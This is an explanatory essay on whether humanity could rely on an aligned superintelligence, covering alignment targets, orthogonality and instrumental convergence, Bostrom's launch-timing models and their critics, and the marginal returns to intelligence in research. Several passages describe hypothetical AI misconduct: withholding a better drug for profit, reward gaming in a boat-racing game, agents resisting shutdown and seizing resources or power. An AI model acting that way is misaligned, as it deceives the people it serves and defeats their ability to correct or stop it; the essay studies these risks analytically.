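# Relying on a superintelligence that is on humanity's side

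## What would it mean to have a superintelligence on humanity's side?

A superintelligence is a system much more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. None exists yet. Many people hope that a superintelligence that wanted to help humanity would quickly solve problems such as disease, ageing and poverty. This hope also assumes that the system would keep serving people far weaker than itself, and that people could use what it gave them.

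Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to the most capable humans in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because although it achieves things no single person could, it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* gives much the same definition, and AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* stresses the book's words "virtually all domains", since AI systems have long surpassed people in narrow fields.

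Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses a narrower term, "powerful AI", in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, though it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Each copy can be less capable than Bostrom's superintelligence, but their number and speed make up much of the difference. Amodei thinks such AI is probably a few years away.

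As of December 2026, AI meets parts of Amodei's description. The leading models have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI still falls short of Bostrom's description because no model far surpasses the best people in nearly every field.

### Three conditions for relying on it

Relying on a system means acting on its answers, or letting it act, without redoing the work oneself. This turns out well only if the system can solve the problem, it is willing to, and people can use and check its help. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. A proposed cancer drug can illustrate this.

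Even if a system is sincerely trying to cure a cancer and doctors can test whatever it proposes, it may fail because it lacks the facts. If nobody has measured how some protein behaves in living patients, a hundred molecules may look equally promising on the existing data, and a trial may show that the one the system picks does nothing.

Now suppose the system has all the knowledge it needs, but its real aim is to increase the revenue of the company that runs it. It has found one compound that would cure patients in a single course and another that holds the tumour back only as long as they keep buying it. It proposes the second. Everything it reports about that drug is true and passes every test. Although trials can expose a bad proposal, they wouldn't show that the system had withheld a better drug.

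A superintelligence might have a cure for a disease and offer it in good faith, with an explanation that no living biologist can follow. Regulators could not tell whether the explanation was correct or dangerously wrong. If they insisted on the usual trials, patients would die during the years of waiting. Skipping the trials would get patients this drug sooner, but regulators would lose their means of catching a harmful one.

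The word "aligned" refers to the condition of willingness. A system is aligned if it actually aims at what the people it serves want or would benefit from, even if it isn't capable enough to be useful to them. A very capable system can still be misaligned.

### What "on our side" could mean

What people want often differs from what would benefit them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several targets that writers on alignment tend to treat as one: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values.

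In the simplest sense, a superintelligence on humanity's side would do what people tell it to do. But literal obedience can go wrong, as it did for King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. In Gabriel's modern example, engineers trained an AI agent to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. Researchers therefore mostly want a system to follow the intention behind an instruction. But intentions can also be foolish or cruel, and so can the preferences that people reveal by their behaviour. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it on reflection.

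A system that served people's interests would do what is good for them, even against their orders. For example, it would not give a worthless remedy to a patient who demanded one. But somebody has to judge what is good for the patient, and if the judge is far more capable than anyone else involved, the patient's own view may count for little.

A superintelligence that shared people's values would go further, because it would care about the same things they do and so act well in situations that nobody had written instructions for. Someone would have to decide which values those are. Bostrom suggested that instead of spelling them out, people could ask the superintelligence to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memory, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. The suggestion is attractive, but it assumes that the system is already willing to give an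 honest estimate.

People have conflicting interests, so we must also ask whose side a superintelligence is on. A patient wants a cheap cure, for example, while the manufacturer wants a return on its investment. LaCroix (2026) observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system may perform almost perfectly and in full view, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others. Bostrom saw the danger that developers would build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. He thought that all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should have a significant share in its help, and that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would secure a very long and good life. Sharing the benefits works well for medicine, which can be copied for everyone, but less well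 where people want incompatible things, such as different laws for the same country.

Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true morality to load into a machine. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) offers a less demanding standard in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. People would probably still differ in their values after any amount of reflection, so "human values" are a range of values rather than a single set. A system whose values fell within that range would be, in expectation, no worse for a given person than a future shaped by some other human, though how reassuring that is depends on who the other human is.

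Economists call a version of this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder or a patient, delegates work to an agent, such as a manager or a doctor, who has aims of its own and often knows more. LaCroix lists the kinds of ignorance that cause trouble: the principal may not see what the agent does (moral hazard), may not be able to judge the agent's abilities or character before hiring (adverse selection), or may know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court. In the idealised model, if both sides have the same information, the principal can write a contract under which even a selfish agent does best by serving her. But if the two know different things, even an agent with exactly her aims can do what she does not want, so a well-meaning agent still needs checking.

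Contracts never cover every case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them to reward functions, the numerical targets developers use to train AI systems, which also fail to capture everything people value. Law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts, and the paper proposes building AI that can fill the gaps in its reward function in a similar way. A superintelligence would know far more than the people it acts for, and they might no longer be able to dismiss it.

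### Forms the help could take

How much people would have to delegate depends on what they build. *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his main types of superintelligence. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own judgement to pursue aims that may be long-range. If asked about cancer, an oracle would describe a drug and leave people to make it. A genie would develop the drug once somebody ordered it to. A sovereign might start developing the drug unasked and decide for itself how much of the world's laboratory capacity to use.

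An oracle is in some respects the safest type, because people decide whether to act on its answers. But Bostrom holds that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they do not differ much in what they could ultimately bring about. An oracle can supply plans for a weapon as readily as for a drug. A genie could describe the results of a command before carrying it out, but Grace doubts that such previews would help much. The future is too large to describe in full, and a system that has unknowingly misunderstood people's values will not know which details to point out. Oversight also takes time, so closely supervised systems may lose out to ones that act alone.

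In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that superintelligence should be pictured as many systems, each superhuman at a bounded task, rather than as one mind. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" could do anything a general agent could, including develop new services. In his model example, a translation system could draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives and still only translate text.

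Drexler applies the idea to cancer in response to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. The institute had warned that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the biosphere's expense or kidnap people as test subjects. In Drexler's version, separate services model tumours, carry out experiments and compare research proposals, and no system is told to cure cancer. Physicians, regulators and legislatures keep their roles and use AI tools to perform them better. By Bostrom's definition, such a collection of services might not be a superintelligence, for the same reason that the scientific community is not one.

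Drexler grants that the services could empower bad actors or help somebody build a dangerous agent. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* says he leaves several questions largely open, including what happens where people want agents anyway. People evidently do want them, since the leading models of 2026 work as agents, alone or in large teams. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, treats such agents as task-focused parts of an organised workflow, which need not have a standing agenda of their own.

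### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues against counting on a sufficiently intelligent system to see for itself that it ought to help. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent could use to calculate endless digits of pi as well as to advance medicine. Even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand them that way.

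The thesis is about what is possible. It gives no probability that a particular system will have a particular goal, and it allows for a superintelligence devoted to humanity. But it does mean that a system clever enough to find the drug won't necessarily want patients to have it.

Bostrom's companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. An agent is more likely to achieve a future goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It has similar reasons to keep its goal unchanged, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. An agent that cared only about the digits of pi could therefore come into conflict with people without any malice, because they use resources and might switch it off. It might cooperate for as long as that served its goal. The same reasoning applies to an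 agent with a benevolent goal, such as curing disease, because it couldn't pursue that goal after being switched off.

One of these tendencies, preserving current goals, also supports the hopeful view. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would not deliberately abandon it, because becoming unfriendly would defeat that goal. He limited the argument to systems that have a definite structure of goals with a clearly identified one at the top. Humans mostly lack such a structure, so he thought the argument need not apply to them.

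That condition is close to the centre of the dispute. Amodei objects that predictions of inevitable power-seeking assume a single, coherent, narrow goal, whereas real models take on a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing in their training data. If Amodei is right, the argument that an AI must seek power is much weaker, and so is Bostrom's assurance that a friendly AI would stay friendly. Amodei still worries, more moderately, that training is hard to control and has already produced strange behaviour in tests, and that some strange behaviour in a highly capable system could be both persistent and destructive, even without a drive for power.

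Grace adds that a system can push towards a result without seizing every opportunity to bring it about, as a thermostat does and, in a more complex way, an employee. Buyers may well prefer such systems, since a relentless maximiser is hard to use safely. Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence is not general. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a small one, and a system with an hour to finish a translation gains nothing by gathering resources. Bostrom had partly anticipated this argument, noting that an agent told to make just 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources forever to check its count, if doing so carried no penalty. Drexler's systems avoid this because their developers penalise waste, so the safety comes from the design and not from the small size of the task.

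Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to establish how much of the claim survives after two other philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, had found the existing arguments wanting. The paper models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards one of a finite set of outcomes. A utility function *u* scores the outcomes from 0 to 1, and the agent takes the branch with the highest expected score. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney picks *u* at random without favouring any outcome. The value of a branch *t* is

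*u(t)* = max *u(l)*, over all *l* in *L(t)*,

where *L(t)* is the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that the agent can still choose from once it has taken that branch. If one branch leaves open everything that another does and something more, its value cannot be lower, whatever the agent wants. To that extent power is useful for almost any goal.

Often, however, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that works as a convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the theory predicts nothing unless we know the agent's goals. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Unlike a translation service, a sovereign superintelligence might have such a chance. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence could well be unrivalled, able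 to bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it.

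## What is the case for giving humanity's hardest problems to a superintelligence?

The idea that people could hand their problems to a far more intelligent machine goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", his term for roughly what writers now call a superintelligence. Such a machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded, in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

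Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. So people would have to trust the machine's advice before they knew they could control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

### The argument and its premises

The modern argument has four premises:

1. Problems such as disease, ageing and poverty are soluble.
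2. They remain unsolved mainly because intelligence is scarce.
3. An aligned superintelligence would supply that intelligence and use it on people's behalf.
4. Every day of delay costs lives.

If all four are true, people have a strong reason to build an aligned superintelligence soon and give it these problems.

The claim that these problems can be solved is most plausible in medicine. Healthy 20-year-olds very rarely die, so a treatment that kept everyone's body in that condition would break no law of nature. The claim is less plausible for a quarrel over territory, where there may be no outcome that both sides would accept. The claim that intelligence is what's missing is more doubtful, because a cure also needs experiments, money and time. Even so, Amodei hoped in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. The third premise depends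 on developers being able to align the system. The harm from delay is the easiest to put into numbers. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing.

### Bostrom's go/no-go calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk that a superintelligence kills everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Bypass surgery might kill the patient, but without it the small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. He thinks this comparison is better than the usual one with Russian roulette, because declining surgery, unlike declining to play roulette, leaves the person in danger.

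His simplest model has two options: launch a superintelligence immediately, or never launch one. A launch kills everyone with probability *x*. If it succeeds, people live another 1,400 years on average, and if nobody ever launches, they live another 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The 40 is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is 0.05–0.08% a year. Somebody whose risk of dying stayed at 0.07% a year would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill people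 at that age.

The general formula uses hazards, meaning yearly risks of death. Let *m*₀ be the hazard without superintelligence and *m*₁ the hazard after a successful launch. If a hazard *m* stays constant, the expected remaining life is 1/*m* years. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be weights for how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Never launching is then worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and launching is worth (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁, so launching is better if

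*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

With the original lifespans and equal weights, this again gives a threshold of 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise only to 98.6%, because it is already close to the maximum of 100%.

The length of life matters much more. If a superintelligence left ageing untouched and raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to about 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. So the figure of 97% depends on superintelligence more or less ending ageing. The threshold depends little on how soon this happens. If the treatments arrived 20 years after the launch and about four people in ten died waiting, the survivors would live so long that average life expectancy would still be about 865 years, and the threshold would be about 95%.

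Bostrom notes, however, that *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The formula therefore gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same value as the certain death of 97% of people. Few people would agree to the second so that the remaining 3% could live for centuries, which suggests that people care about more than average life expectancy.

### Adding the option to wait

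A patient can put off an operation in the hope of a better surgeon, and people could put off a launch while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's second model assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks by a fixed proportion every year, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the rate of safety progress. Meanwhile people go on dying at the old rate. If the launch takes place at time *t*, life expectancy is

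*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second counts the years after it, multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it succeeds. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. Substituting *t** back into the formula for risk shows that people should launch as soon as the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk. Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile only while safety work removes more risk than the 2.5% yearly chance of dying from something else.

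The table gives this acceptable risk for three rates of safety progress, along with the best wait for three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk at launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

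If the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching immediately would give people 700 more years of life on average. Waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch. If the risk falls very fast, a short wait removes most of it. If it falls very slowly, waiting achieves little, and launching immediately can be the best option in the model even with a 50% chance that everyone dies.

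That last result depends heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, so people give each year of life about 3% less weight than the year before. The later centuries of a 1,400-year life then count for almost nothing, and the threshold in the go/no-go model drops from 97% to about 44%. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from nothing to 29 years. It returns to nothing if life after the launch is also twice as good, and becomes 4.4 years if people value each extra year somewhat less the more years they already have. If safety work instead halves the risk every year, none of these changes shifts the best wait by a full year.

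Bostrom expects safety progress to be moderate until a system is ready to deploy, because until then researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it and use it to help with their research. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a long slowdown as the tractable problems run out. In many versions of this model, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

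In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Such tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still improve the expected outcome if whoever is in charge acts on the results, launching early after a run of passes and holding back after failures.

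### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist here, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who might be born later count too, so extinction is also bad because it would prevent all the lives that could have followed. Bostrom is well known for arguing from the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he concluded that even a very long delay in technological development could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the belief that ordinary standards of policy don't apply to AI, and traces that belief to Bostrom's 2003 work.

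In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the person-affecting assumption gives Bostrom a way to avoid responsibility. Häggström argues that readers will remember the case for an early launch, while Bostrom can tell critics that he was only working out what follows from one assumption. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom answered that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct by itself. He said that it may be part of a more complex view, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies.

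Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that by this reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, because they were dying too. If they had, he argued, humanity would probably have died out long ago. The formula doesn't justify taking the slimmest chances, because even 1,400 years of life are not worth a gamble that succeeds less than about 3% of the time. But it would have justified a gamble with a 5% chance of success, and if our ancestors had taken that gamble and lost, nobody alive today would exist.

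Bostrom replied that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people, and often leave later generations in debt. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the plainest way do not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka accepted that most people care less about future generations than about themselves. But the model needs the much stronger assumption that people would be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive had a happy life, which he denied.

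People alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. Kulveit's examples include wanting their children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world they understand. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may prefer a later launch of superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may prefer an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström suspects that the average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

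Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive. The surgery comparison makes the omission easy to miss, because a heart patient risks only their own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Bostrom answers that people can study the trade-offs without first settling who ought to decide.

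People would disagree about when to launch a superintelligence, depending on how long they expect to live. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch at a risk of about 48%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to about 11%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, favours an earlier date, since the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait.

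### Whether rushing would forfeit the benefits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and argue for it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't dispute the benefits, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. But in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they argue that people who rush will get none of those benefits. A misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including the sick and old people whom rushing seems to save.

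Much of this disagreement is about the size of the risk. If the risk is 99%, people shouldn't launch under Bostrom's go/no-go formula either. Under his timing model, they should then wait about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and forever if it doesn't fall at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also call "now or never" a false choice, which is a fair objection to the go/no-go model but not to the timing models, which allow for waiting.

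Yudkowsky and Soares add that the dying have other options. Biomedical research can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI systems can speed it up. People can also have their brains preserved after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them, though nobody has yet been revived this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think combining these methods gives the sick better odds than an AI that probably wouldn't care about them.

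Bostrom's reasoning supports part of this reply, because lowering the ordinary death rate means fewer people die during a delay. He says that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, after decades of safety research. But he doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and reach billions of people. Such systems might even raise death rates by helping someone make a biological weapon.

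Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can just choose the launch date, and a badly executed pause could push development into military programmes or less cautious countries, or become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the lead is currently only a few months, so the pause could not last long.

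### What alignment would leave unsolved

In all these models, a launch either kills people or gives them long and healthy lives. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) criticises a similar assumption, which it calls the "all or nothing" view. On this view, either developers fail to align superintelligence and humanity permanently loses power, or they succeed and the system solves every other problem. If this were right, nobody would need to prepare for anything except alignment.

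"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" predicts that AI capable of research will bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To show what this might be like, it describes the events of 1925 to 2025 as if they had happened ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert thought that if they had been given only 24 hours to decide in the real crisis, they would have chosen a much riskier course. Human thought and political institutions would not speed up along with technology, so people would face more such decisions with less time for each.

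MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait for superintelligence. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value. But other problems may arise before there is a superintelligence to solve them. A political leader or the head of an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could then be perfectly aligned with the people who had seized power, and because they would control it, asking it to restore the balance of power would be no use.

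Some solutions are possible only before anyone builds superintelligence. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each has a reason to sign, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is worth more to it than a 20% chance of having them all. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason. Early rules can also set lasting precedents. The main treaty on outer space has lasted almost 60 years with little change, so rules that governments write in the next few years might determine who owns the resources of the solar system.

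*Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI may not be good enough to solve the problems it causes until it is highly capable, which is when those problems arise. One of its examples is sharing wealth between countries. Even if the countries where AI companies are based paid all their citizens an income, it would be hard to persuade the United States to share vast sums with Russia and China.

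People could also ignore good advice. Politicians often choose advisers for loyalty or ideology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some would follow a superintelligence only when it told them what they already believed. They therefore recommend starting now to build trustworthy AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments, and removing the rules that prevent officials from using the best models.

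In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escaped control, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. A system that faithfully served its user could help that user build a weapon. In his view, much alignment research speeds up progress towards such capabilities without protecting the world from them. This kind of misuse is a serious problem for a system that obeys instructions, but less so for one that shares most people's values and would refuse to help.

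Developers would then have to decide what the system should refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the President. Its developers would have to decide how sure it must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Alignment techniques can make a system follow whichever rule its developers choose, but choosing the rule is a political decision.

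The moral status of AI systems is an even harder problem. Nobody knows what makes a being conscious, so people may create vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether they can suffer. Asking the AIs might not help, because companies have a financial reason to train them to deny being sentient whether or not they are, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. If people decided that AIs deserved political rights, granting each copy a vote would give most of the power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

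Superintelligence could still help a great deal with politics. Many conflicts continue because neither side can trust the other's promises or safely reveal its own secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could exchange confidential information, work out a deal, and then forget everything except its terms. They also think AI could make treaties easier to verify, including a ban on biological weapons that all major countries would probably like. Such tools would help wherever both sides would prefer a particular agreement to continued conflict. But if two governments each insist on ruling all of the same territory, no such agreement exists, and somebody would still need to tell an aligned superintelligence which of them should give way.

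## How much can greater intelligence speed up the solving of a problem?

The case for building a superintelligence assumes that disease, ageing and poverty persist mainly because intelligence is scarce. Economists examine such claims by looking at an input's marginal return, which is the extra output that one more unit of it would bring if the other inputs stayed the same. An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so its marginal return to pilots is low. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task and how soon.

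Dario Amodei expects the benefit of greater intelligence to differ from field to field, depending on what else the work requires. He argues that powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could not transform the world in a few days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. But he finds it just as implausible that such AI would add very little.

### Five limits on what intelligence can do

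Amodei names five factors that can limit progress however intelligent the researchers are. One is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and scientists often cannot plan an experiment until they know the result of the previous one. If a cancer project needs six experiments in a row and each takes four months, it will take two years even if a machine does all the planning instantly.

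A lack of data can also limit how much greater intelligence helps. Particle physicists have devised many theories but cannot choose between them, because accelerators have produced too few of the measurements needed to do so. A superintelligence might do little better until someone built a larger accelerator, although it could help build one faster.

Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

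Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight. An aligned system would accept many of these constraints because it would not want to break laws or harm people, so alignment makes it slower in this respect. The last factor is physical laws, which no system can break. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

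Good's intelligence explosion would leave all these factors in place. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will speed up other sciences less than people imagine, because something other than intelligence will limit their progress.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years after it first exists. He guesses that this would include prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

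The forecast is for a tenfold speed-up. It is based on an estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Amodei thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and that nearly everything else in medicine follows from them.

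Amodei has several reasons for thinking these discoveries depend on talent. The same few people often make more than one of them, which would be surprising if they came from luck or long searches. Many began as small projects that other scientists thought unpromising. Some could have come years earlier. CRISPR is part of the immune system of bacteria, and by his account biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

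The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed the sequences in the 1980s, but no experiment showed that they defend bacteria against viruses until 2007. Part of the delay was therefore laboratory work, which a more intelligent reader of the literature would still have had to wait for. Hindsight also makes the right connection look easy to find among thousands of biological curiosities that led nowhere. And scientists who make one great discovery tend to get better laboratories and more money, which may help explain why they make another. Still, if even a few important discoveries require only connecting facts that biologists already know, a system that has read everything should find them quickly.

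Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold speed-up because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would require progress at least a hundred times as fast. A decade would leave time for several rounds of experiments, with huge numbers running in parallel, while in a single year almost everything would have to work the first time.

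### Research as a set of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a quantitative model of Amodei's question. The model treats research as a large set of tasks, such as choosing a question, designing a molecule, testing it on cells and writing up the results. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do a share γ of the tasks, and people do the rest. An index *M* measures the machines' average productivity at the tasks they do.

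Progress depends on how the tasks combine. If *r*(*j*) is the output at task *j*, the rate of progress is proportional to

*R* = [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ),

where the integral runs over all the tasks. This is a kind of average, and the number θ determines which kind. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, which teachers use to mark exams, so a brilliant answer to one question makes up for a poor answer to another. With a lower θ, the weakest tasks count for more. Jones gave the example of a rocket in a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026). If the engine is missing, the rocket won't fly, however good its other parts are.

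Jones assumes that θ is below zero, which makes every task a potential bottleneck, and mostly uses −1. When θ is −1, the average is the harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, their ordinary average and harmonic mean are both 1. If a machine then raises the output of one task to infinity, the ordinary average becomes infinite too, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

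Next, Jones gives a laboratory a fixed budget *D* and supposes that it spends the money so as to make progress as fast as possible. It should move money between tasks until an extra dollar would speed up progress equally wherever it went. Let *c*(*j*) be the cost of one unit of output at task *j*. When θ = −1, the best plan makes the output at each task proportional to 1/√*c*(*j*). Spending on the task is cost times output, so it is proportional to √*c*(*j*). With this plan, the formula for *R* becomes

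*R* = *D* / [∫ √*c*(*j*) d*j*]².

Each task adds to the total in the square brackets in proportion to its share of the budget. So to see how much a better machine would help, we need to know what share of the budget is spent on the tasks it would do.

### What unlimited intelligence would add

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones assigns the remaining third to machines. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, those tasks would cost nothing, the total in the brackets would fall to two thirds of its old value, and progress would speed up by a factor of (3/2)² = 2.25.

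Time and money contribute equally to this gain. The harmonic mean works like Amdahl's law in computer science, which treats a program's running time as the sum of the times its parts take. The machine tasks used to take a third of the time and now take none, so the whole job goes 1.5 times as fast. They also used to take a third of the money, which the laboratory can now spend on its human tasks. Those tasks then go 1.5 times as fast as well, so the overall speedup is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

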